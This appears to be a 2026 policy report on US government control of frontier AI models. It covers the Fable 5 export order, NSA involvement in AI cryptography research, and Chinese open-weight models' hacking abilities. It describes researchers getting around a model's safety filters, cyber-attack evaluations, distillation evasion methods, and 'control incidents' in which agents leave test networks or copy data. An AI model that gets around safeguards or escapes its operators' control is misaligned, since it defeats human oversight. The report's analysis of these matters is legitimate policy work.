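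Lawyers also doubted that using a hosted model is an export. Fable 5's weights stay on the company's servers, and users receive only answers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests members thought existing law did not cover it.

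The department could argue that a foreign rival might copy much of a model's skill by training another model on its answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because of how the deemed-export rule treats ordinary software. The rule covers source code, which programmers can read, but not object code, which computers run, even though engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, work out the source code from the object code.

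In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) considers the government's position plausible if the controlled item is the model's output. An answer that helped someone develop a controlled hacking tool could itself count as technology under export law. But that argument covers only dangerous answers. To justify blocking all answers to all foreigners, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. Rozenshtein thinks the model's weights fit export law best, but a control on the weights alone would affect Anthropic's foreign staff and hardly any customers.

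Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick to explain the order. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they asked whether the department had completed the consultation and public notice that the 2018 act requires before it names an emerging technology. They also asked whether officials had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and who would decide when the public could use Fable 5 again.

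On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike the order down. It argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the 2018 act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the order a week later. Anthropic had complied within five hours and then negotiated. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and was already in court with the Pentagon, so a second long lawsuit could have harmed it more than a few weeks without its best models. The government can therefore get a company to comply with such an order even if its legal basis is weak.

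### Other powers over a model

An export order can stop a company from offering a model but can't make it hand over the weights. The government has several other powers, including those under the sanctions law that Harvard Law Review considered as an alternative basis for the June order.

| Power | What it reaches | Why it stops short of custody |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions under emergency economic powers | Dealings with foreigners, including some cloud services | The company keeps the model, and Congress has exempted "informational materials", which may include a model's answers |
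| Defense Production Act | The president can make companies put government orders ahead of other customers' and can direct scarce materials and facilities | The government gets goods or services and pays for them; Congress let the act's original power to requisition property lapse in the 1950s |
| Secrecy order on an invention | When a defence agency objects to publication, the patent office can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret | The inventor still owns the invention, and a developer can avoid such an order by not applying for a patent |
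| Classification | Information that the government owns or controls, or that a company produces for it | It doesn't cover a model that a company trains with its own money for its own customers |
| Purchase | A subscription, a copy of the weights, exclusive rights or the whole company | The owner has to agree to sell, and a subscription or a single copy leaves the company free to serve others |

Private work can be classified in one field, nuclear weapons design, because the Atomic Energy Act makes information about it secret no matter who produces it. Congress would have to pass a similar law before officials could treat a company's hacking model the same way.

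The government could gain full custody by buying the company, but the price would be very high. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in 2026, more than 350 times what Congress gave Cyber Command for fiscal year 2025. The government can also force a sale, but it needs authority from Congress and must pay fair compensation. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War.

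An agency could more easily buy a model and classify it. If the NSA paid a company to train a model for the agency's use alone, officials could classify the weights from the start, without having to take them from anyone, and hold the model much as they hold an exploit from a contractor. But the company could keep selling its other models, so the agency would control one model without being able to stop anyone else from getting similar capabilities.

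### Reasons for the order, and objections to it

The government never published a full explanation. In his letter, Lutnick cited the rules on foreign military intelligence but gave no facts to show why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. According to Sacks, the technique made a "cyber weapon" usable. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official told Fox Business that the company had not taken the request seriously enough.

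Anthropic replied that the technique revealed nothing dangerous. It repeated the researchers' work on other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, including its own smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had read Amazon's findings at Anthropic's request, also thought the government had overreacted. If they are right, withdrawing Fable 5 kept nothing in Amazon's report from foreign spies, who could get it all from other models.

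The government had a better argument than that result suggests. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. On this view, a small gap in the safeguards of a very capable model matters more because it may lead to a larger one, and those safeguards block more dangerous abilities than a weaker model has. Anthropic answered that it had set its filters to block many harmless requests as a margin of safety, and that Amazon had got around the filters only for requests within that margin. Anthropic also admits that no developer can make safeguards that are impossible to get around. If officials treated every gap as a reason for withdrawal, they could keep any sufficiently capable model off the market.

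Lutnick also blocked Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deliberately given to selected partners with fewer safeguards. An earlier quarrel about those partners explains that decision better than Amazon's findings do. Weeks before the order, Anthropic showed officials a list of 111 organisations it planned to add to Project Glasswing, and later told them about roughly 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China, according to a Washington Post report cited in Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*. Anthropic cut that company off when the government asked. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) had already reported that suspected Chinese access to Mythos was part of the reason for the order. Anthropic said the White House never mentioned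 suspected Chinese access in their talks about Fable 5.

Critics called the order arbitrary because it applied to one company and set no standard that others could follow, and Rozenshtein described the letter as "standardless". Some observers suspected the order was revenge for Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use, especially after Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, celebrated it. Sacks denied any connection. OpenAI got no such letter, but the government had also asked it to hold back GPT-5.6, which weakens the claim that officials cared only about Anthropic. The complaint about standards still applies, because neither company could look up what it had to do to get its model approved.

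Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it asked for a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The government would probably have failed that test with the evidence made public in June.

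Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require the evaluators who test models to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". The bill's test for blocking a model is also narrower than the one Amodei proposed in a June essay, which would have let the government stop models that outside assessors found to pose "unacceptable risks". Under the bill, the government might have no case against a model that made intrusions much easier for thousands of criminals if no single catastrophe was imminent. A court hearing would have protected Anthropic from a 90-minute ultimatum, but Congress could require a hearing and still set a lower bar for blocking models.

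### The intelligence agencies' part

A civilian department issued the order at Trump's direction. Politico reported, according to Digital Today, that Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles were among those who held an emergency meeting after Amazon's warning. Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick took part in the calls with Amodei. None of these four officials works for an intelligence agency.

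Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that, before Anthropic released Fable 5, the NSA was urging the administration to impose emergency export controls. The report attributes the loss of trust to the growing list of Mythos users and the Korean company, so the agency was apparently worried mainly about who had the model. No published account says the agency also wanted to stop foreign organisations from repairing their networks.

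The evidence for the NSA's part in ending the order is stronger, though it also comes from unnamed sources. A US official told Axios that the NSA and Commerce's testing centre judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, which led to further fixes. On 27 June Axios reported that other agencies had cleared Fable 5 for release but the Pentagon and the NSA had not. Commerce lifted the controls three days later, after the heads of various agencies approved. In practice the NSA could hold up a commercial model for at least a few days, though the executive order of 2 June had not given it that power.

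The NSA did not run the process, however. Lutnick signed the letters, and his department's staff led the technical talks with Anthropic, according to Axios. If the Post's report is right, the NSA wanted the government to restrict a model because of its hacking skill, as the forecasters had expected. But the Commerce Department administers the restriction the agency asked for, and none of these accounts describes the agency asking for the weights.

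## The NSA, unreleased models and encryption in autumn 2026

In June the NSA had been less visible than the Commerce Department, but in early December Axios and Reuters reported that it had a much larger role. They reported that the agency was examining unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that leading AI companies had paused research into the mathematics behind encryption at the government's request. That mathematics matters more to the NSA than almost any single software flaw.

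### Why encryption is different

When a shopper sends a card number to an online shop, the two computers need a shared secret, even though they have had no earlier contact and others may be intercepting their messages. They get one by using mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, a widely used method, relies on multiplication being easier to do than to reverse. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding those two numbers from 3,233 takes longer. With the 600-digit numbers that real systems use, no published method would finish in a useful time. Nobody has proved that a quick method can't exist, but cryptographers trust RSA because many people have tried to break it and failed.

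EternalBlue, the NSA exploit that leaked in 2017, worked only on Windows computers whose owners had not installed a patch. A quick way to break RSA would work on every product that uses RSA. No patch could remove the weakness, so everyone would have to switch to another method, which can take a large organisation years. A spy who had recorded a foreign ministry's encrypted messages could also read them without breaking into anything, and the ministry would never notice.

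The spy could also read old messages, because new encryption doesn't protect messages that somebody copied years ago, whereas a patch protects a computer from the day its owner installs it. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's 2 December warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. The NSA presumably does the same with foreign messages.

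Both of the agency's main jobs therefore depend on this mathematics. In an October press release, the NSA (2026) described itself as the government's leader in cryptology, which includes foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity. A way to break RSA would let its analysts read other countries' secrets, and let other countries read American ones if they also found it. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which determines whether agencies disclose software flaws, is poorly suited to such a discovery because it relies on a product's maker being able to prepare a patch quietly, and RSA has no such maker.

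### What the companies found

Unreleased models produced two separate sets of results, which many people confused.

Anthropic published the first set on 30 November. It concerns lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the newer standards that NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA, but nobody has built one. Anthropic's models found a theoretical attack on two of these newer standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A cryptographer at MIT said the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026). Otto (2026) explains in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the papers only slightly weaken the mathematics behind the two standards.

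The second set is secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and have always existed. The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's newer standards, which use different mathematics. They also said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

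The reassurance about the newer standards covers only the secret findings. Anthropic's published papers do slightly weaken the mathematics behind two of those standards. The joint statement is accurate, since it describes the two sets of results as unrelated, but someone who read only its opening could conclude that AI had found nothing against the newer standards.

Switching to the new methods still makes sense, because the old ones have a weakness of unknown size, while the known attack on the new ones needs an impossibly large machine. The NSA has announced no plan to abandon ML-KEM (Johnson, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, 2026). But researchers expect attacks to improve, so Otto (*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026) suggests judging organisations by how quickly they can replace any method that fails.

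Outsiders can't judge how serious the secret findings are. Johnson points out that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards, or said whether the findings break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that someone had briefed his company. He told people to assume the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, another common encryption method. British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery affects encryption now in use, but they too saw "no immediate threat".

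Axios gave a more alarming description. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Even if they were right, the public might not face an immediate threat. An attack that required very expensive computing time would be useless to someone stealing card numbers, but a government might pay for it to read a rival's military messages.

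### The reported pause

VandeHei reported on 6 December that the companies and the administration had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics. The administration asked them to pause this work. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work, because the companies are responsible for their own security. VandeHei could not establish whether all three had paused.

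Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, separately reported the same day that all three companies had paused their work at the NSA's request (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had almost stopped in November. The Information had reported OpenAI's pause on 30 November.

Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering permanent rules and had shown them to the companies. Under these rules, people doing sensitive code-breaking work with AI would need government security clearances, companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption, and the NSA would get a first look at any significant finding. Anthropic and OpenAI are already doing part of this. They said on 5 December that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop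 new attacks on widely used encryption.

All of this comes from unnamed sources. VandeHei doesn't say how many people he spoke to or where they work, and the two news organisations may have shared some sources. The NSA responded on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It said it was working with the companies because foreign intelligence services were targeting "their models, research, and people", according to Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*.

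That is not quite a denial, because the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research on encryption (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). It could have asked for a pause in this one field and still believed it was not slowing technology as a whole. *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the agency did not immediately reply to a request for further comment.

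In their joint statement, the companies argued against a pause without mentioning one. They wrote that American laboratories were not the only ones doing research, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They are unlikely to have included this in a statement meant to calm the public unless someone wanted to slow the work. The administration probably did ask for a pause. It is less certain that the request came from the NSA, or that every company agreed.

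VandeHei also writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He doesn't name the models or explain what "rejected" means, which makes this broader claim harder to check. The government had openly forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and had persuaded OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, so "several" could mean just those three. Nobody has publicly identified any other models that officials have blocked.

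### The Super Intelligence Force

In October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force as the administration's public body for AI policy. (Trump has been trying to rename AI "super intelligence".) Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and they report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press.

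Clayton's usual job includes overseeing the NSA. VandeHei thinks the agency's hidden work on AI "almost certainly" influenced Trump's choice of Clayton, but gives no evidence beyond this oversight role. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the new job also extends well beyond spying, into domestic technology and economic policy.

The charter that the task force adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how its leaders divided the work. The president's science advisers will write a report on risks to computer networks and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and how to keep models under control. Michael will build a system for companies to warn the government early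 about break-ins, ways around their safeguards and similar problems. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will run a working group on the accord that AI companies signed in September.

No published account describes the task force as having its own power to license a model, block it or take its weights. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to a White House account that Bloomberg cited. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that it is instead using existing law to get companies to behave responsibly. Existing law is still powerful, because it includes the export controls that took Fable 5 off the market. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned all AI companies that late reports and inadequate fixes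 "will not be tolerated".

The September accord has even less legal force. The chief executives who signed it voluntarily promised to police their own work, and Trump called the promise "morally binding". The government probably couldn't sue a company for refusing a pause, but it could accuse the company of breaking its word to the president. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on 5 December, the day of the companies' joint statement on encryption, Clayton said it was critical for them to act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord".

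The NSA also has a public office for this work, the Super Intelligence Security Center. In October the centre joined CISA, Commerce's testing centre and others in publishing ten practices for "control incidents". In these incidents, an AI agent does something significant in the real world that its user did not intend, such as leaving its test network or copying sensitive data to another system. The agencies "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt the practices but don't require them to.

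This centre is probably an older one with a new name. Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023) reports that the NSA announced an AI Security Center that year, within the part of the agency that works with private companies on cybersecurity. The agency's website now lists the Super Intelligence Security Center in the same part. The NSA therefore had an office for AI security well before any model alarmed it.

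### How much control this was

Companies' progress reports and the NSA's examinations of their models count as testing. If the reports of a pause and of rejected models are right, the government also secured restrictions, but by asking instead of ordering. The NSA's director already decides which models the voluntary testing framework covers, but it gives officials no power to stop research.

In one way, the pause went further than the June export order, which covered only who could use two finished models. The pause limited what a company's own researchers could do with models on its own machines. That would still have fallen short of custody, because the state would have been deciding only one use of those models rather than all of them. No published account describes a company handing over its weights.

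Under the proposed rules, the NSA could get much of what it might want from custody of a model without taking it, so it would have less reason to seize the weights, at least for code-breaking. It would see the most valuable results first and help control who could work on them, while the company kept the model, paid for the computers and went on selling other services. The government treats Trenchant, the contractor that builds exploits for it, in a similar way.

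This is the closest the US government came in 2026 to what the forecasters had in mind. An intelligence agency was reportedly asking for the restriction, and drafting the rules to follow it, because of what the models could do. But the models' skill at breaking codes prompted this, rather than their skill at breaking into computers. An agency founded to break codes might react more strongly to that than to a new Windows vulnerability.

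### A step towards custody, or cooperation?

Cheng and Katzke predicted in 2024 that the government would gain control of AI companies one policy at a time, including through control over key staff. A clearance requirement would be an example, because the government could take a researcher off a project by withdrawing a clearance, and most foreign researchers could not get one. Companies would also find it hard to refuse an informal request after seeing what happened to Fable 5, and they could not challenge a request in court as they could an order.

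The same events can also look like successful cooperation. The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly, and none of the accounts suggests that anyone forced them to. The NSA then publicly urged the owners of national security systems to change their encryption sooner. The warning came earlier than the companies had expected, and VandeHei reports that they welcomed it. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed it. VandeHei calls the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking".

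The public warning is good evidence against the suspicion that the NSA wanted these weaknesses mainly for spying. Once an organisation changes its encryption, the old weakness no longer exposes its new messages, so an agency that cared only about reading them would have kept quiet. But the NSA had little hope of keeping the secret. Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses within months, and Google was making progress on similar mathematics. A foreign laboratory might well have been next, and American government networks needed better encryption before that happened. The warning therefore doesn't show what the NSA would do with a weakness that only it knew about.

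Whether the pause was wise depends on how adversaries would learn the same mathematics. If China would have to steal it, a pause leaves less to steal while everyone changes their encryption. But if Chinese researchers would find it anyway, a pause mostly holds back the Americans who could have warned the public. The headline of Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, quotes the second view, that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

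The likely timing supports the second view. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish changing their own encryption in the first half of 2027, and hospitals and small utilities will probably take much longer. A pause of a few months might keep thieves from getting a particular discovery, but a pause until everyone was safe would last years, and other researchers would probably catch up before it ended. A short pause is therefore much easier to defend than permanent rules.

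A refusal would help to show whether the companies were free to turn down the request to pause. The request was voluntary if a company could refuse it and keep its government contracts and its freedom to sell abroad, but not if officials then found a legal reason to block its next model. One of the three companies may already have refused, since VandeHei could not tell whether all of them paused.

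### What the secrecy costs

The government has good reasons to hide the details of a weakness. If it named the affected method, attackers would know where to look, and even knowing that a weakness exists can encourage people to keep looking for it.

But partial secrecy also did some harm. During the week of the NSA's warning, people online speculated that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being exposed. Rumours spread that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, the 55-year-old problem of whether every puzzle whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply, while shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. A US official told Axios, "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food."

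An attacker would gain nothing from knowing whether the government asked for a pause, which law it relied on or how many models it has held back. VandeHei, who approves of the government's approach, likens it to "a secret regulatory regime" and finds it unclear why officials keep it hidden. If the rules and requests were public, companies and outsiders could check whether officials were harder on one company than on another. This matters particularly to Anthropic, which was still fighting the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, over the company's supply-chain label.

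The public also can't tell how long the NSA knew about the weaknesses before its warning. Talks reportedly began in the summer and the warning came on 2 December, but the companies won't say exactly when they made the discoveries. The agency could have spent the time protecting American networks, reading foreign messages or both. A rule giving it a first look would create the same uncertainty after every new finding. The equities process has deadlines, measured in working days, for deciding what to do about software flaws and telling their makers, but published accounts of the proposed rules mention no deadline for warning anyone.

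The government could fix part of this without revealing any mathematics. It already publishes a yearly count of the software flaws it discloses. It could also publish how many models it has asked companies to delay or withdraw, for how long and under what legal authority. It could give the names and technical reasons to the congressional intelligence committees in secret.

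## Chinese and open-weight models beyond an American agency's reach

The US government can influence an American company through an export letter, a contract or a call from the White House. But Moonshot AI is in Beijing, and since November 2026 anyone has been able to download the weights of its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. An American agency can use and test this model, even though the US framework for testing new models excludes open-weight ones. But the agency can't decide who else gets the model or take it away from people who already have a copy. The benefit to an agency of taking custody of an American model would therefore depend partly on how soon models like Moonshot's catch up.

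### What Moonshot took out

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is a version of Kimi K3, released in July, with much more post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training. The model got better at exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot attributed the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the training exercises. Maier adds that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, though the security exercises made the improvement predictable.

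Moonshot removed the security material from both stages before the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts, using a test built on recently published flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model chooses, with the usual defences switched on. The uncut version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version 81 percent. K3 had solved 33.3 percent, and V4.1-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, solved 85.7 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

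The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but cancelled only about a sixth of its gain over K3. The test may have had just 21 tasks, since all four scores fit that number; the models would have solved 19, 17, 7 and 18. In that case, the model solved only two fewer tasks without the security material, and chance could explain the difference.

Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). The company says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A developer could meet that standard with every new model and still give everyone the hacking skill of the best closed models a few months later. Moonshot argues that this skill should spread gradually and that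 open models help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review. Attackers with enough computing power could also train the released model on the kind of material that Moonshot left out.

The test covers only part of a real intrusion, because someone has already found the flaw and the model doesn't have to choose a target, get into a network or avoid notice. It may also be easier than other tests of the same skill. K3 made programs run its own code in a third of Moonshot's tasks, but in none of ExploitBench's 41. Still, exploits for published flaws are useful to criminals, because many organisations are slow to install patches. The automated attack system that Google described in November wrote exploits of this kind.

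### How many months behind?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag by finding the closed model that each new open-weight model matches and counting the months between their releases. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The tests were 70 short tasks, each attempted five times, and simulated attacks on whole networks. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the lag had "broadly held".

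| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| The Last Ones (32-step network attack) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Three new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4.5 months |

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the December tests, which are the most useful because the networks had better defences than those in earlier tests. The first test used a small company's network with antivirus software on every machine. K3.1 Pro started inside the network and completed the 23-step attack in three of ten attempts, while Mythos 5 completed it in two. In a harder version, the models started outside with no passwords and only a vulnerable website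 to attack. K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts. Mythos 5 never finished but did about as well on average.

Each successful run of K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker would spend roughly $140 per break-in on the easier network and $420 on the harder one. K3.1 Pro also didn't refuse anything. AISI had to test Mythos 5 with its safeguards switched off, but tested K3.1 Pro as Moonshot sold it.

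Neither model could break into the third network, whose designers had left no known way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke in on every run they completed. As in AISI's earlier tests, nobody was watching for intruders. With only ten or 12 attempts on each network, AISI could have missed a modest difference between the two models.

Other tests show that the lag depends on what counts as catching up. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, reported that K3 had completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. Mythos Preview had first completed it about three months earlier. But by then the best closed models were succeeding six or seven times in ten. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. On ExploitBench, the leading models ran their own code in about 20 of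 the 41 tasks that K3 had failed.

The security company Irregular saw much the same pattern. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on its CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks. Closed models began solving some of them in early 2026, and K3 did so that summer, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The strongest closed models were still much better at the hardest tests. Irregular thinks K3's difficulty in reliably working through setbacks was a bigger weakness than its knowledge of security.

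About five months is a reasonable estimate of open models' lag in late 2026, within AISI's range of four to seven. The estimate is less certain for writing exploits, because AISI's December tests didn't cover that skill and the best evidence on K3.1 Pro comes from Moonshot itself. AISI also thinks its July tests slightly underestimated open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Even seven months is far shorter than the couple of years that Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024.

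### What custody of a closed model would gain

Suppose open-weight models lag six months behind the best closed ones, and an agency takes a new closed model on 1 January, the day its maker had planned to release it. By 1 July anyone can download a model that is about as good. If the agency spends January and February on legal work, staff clearances and moving the weights to a secure site, it gets four months of exclusive use. If a foreign government's spy copies the weights on 1 April, the agency's lead over that government is only one month, though criminals still have to wait until July.

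The agency could gain time by taking the model before its release, since AISI measures the gap between releases and companies often use a model for weeks before releasing it. But these calculations also assume that no other American company sells a similar model in the meantime. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview within weeks, so the agency might have to take two or three models to keep one model's abilities to itself.

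A rival can also catch up without stealing a model's weights, through distillation, which is training its own model on the other model's answers. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of systematically distilling American models since at least late 2024: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models. In their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and say it greatly shortens the time needed to develop a model.

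According to the three agencies, the companies collected billions of tokens in millions of exchanges. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They also sent requests through cloud providers and resellers that hide who the customer is, and through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". Their software switched to another route when an American company blocked one.

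AISI allows a model 100 million tokens for a single attempt at The Last Ones, so ten attempts can use a billion. A company therefore can't rely on volume alone to find people copying its model, especially when they spread their requests over many accounts.

The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the copying, a weaker claim than saying it ordered it. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported a similar White House accusation in April. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have a commercial interest in stopping cheaper rivals from learning from their products, had made their own accusations earlier in the year. The agencies responded by publishing the copying methods and recommending defences to the companies. The NSA did not use the advisory to argue that the government should hold the models.

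If an agency took custody of a model, nobody outside the agency could query it. That would prevent distillation, which means training another model on its answers, except by those who had already collected answers. If Chinese companies owed their models' hacking skill mainly to distillation, withholding the best American models would make the Chinese lag longer than six months.

K3 is weak evidence for that. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training it on answers from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says K3's poor hacking results fit the accusation. Fable's safeguards block most hacking requests, so a model trained on its answers would learn a lot about programming and little about hacking. But the public could use Fable 5 for only about three days in June and two weeks in July before K3 came out.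 Moonshot could have gathered many answers in that time but would have had very little time to train on them.

K3.1 Pro is more of a problem for the argument. Its score on Moonshot's test more than doubled in about three months, and the company attributes the improvement to its own training. Moonshot has reason not to disclose any copying, so its account may be incomplete. But the account is consistent with Anthropic's finding that models get better at hacking as they get better at programming in general. If both companies are right, China's developers would keep producing better hacking models, though perhaps more slowly, after an American agency cut off access to the best ones.

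### What the Chinese state collects

Since September 2021, China's government has required makers of software and network equipment in China to report any flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it, whether a person or a model found it. The ministry passes the reports to the police ministry and the national computer emergency team. The rules also forbid sharing details of an unpublished flaw with foreigners other than the product's maker.

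In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business discovered Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a program that a large share of the world's servers used, and told the American foundation that maintains the program. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with the cloud business for six months because the business had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

The evidence that Chinese spies benefit is strong but circumstantial. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council in 2023, reported that an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, was among the bodies with access to the emergency team's reports. In 2022, Microsoft said that hackers based in China had used more zero-days since the reporting rule took effect, and that the rule was a likely reason. Neither finding links a particular flaw reported by a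 company to a break-in.

A report within two days is valuable to an intelligence service because flaws take so long to fix. At the median pace Lbath and colleagues found, a service that saw a report in the first week would have about three months to use the flaw before a patch existed, and longer against organisations that were slow to install it.

The American equities process decides whether the government tells a company about a flaw, while the Chinese rule requires the company to tell the government. As AI models find more flaws, the Chinese state should therefore receive more reports, and it can benefit from the models without holding them. A router company in Shenzhen that searches its own code must report the flaws it finds, whether it uses K3.1 Pro or Claude.

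In October 2026 Beijing also proposed export controls on the technology itself, which would ban the export of AI that generates malicious software or alters it to escape detection. The draft would restrict exports of AI tools for finding flaws as well, according to Baptista. Beijing's stated concern is that others could use such tools against infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. American officials gave similar reasons for worrying about Mythos.

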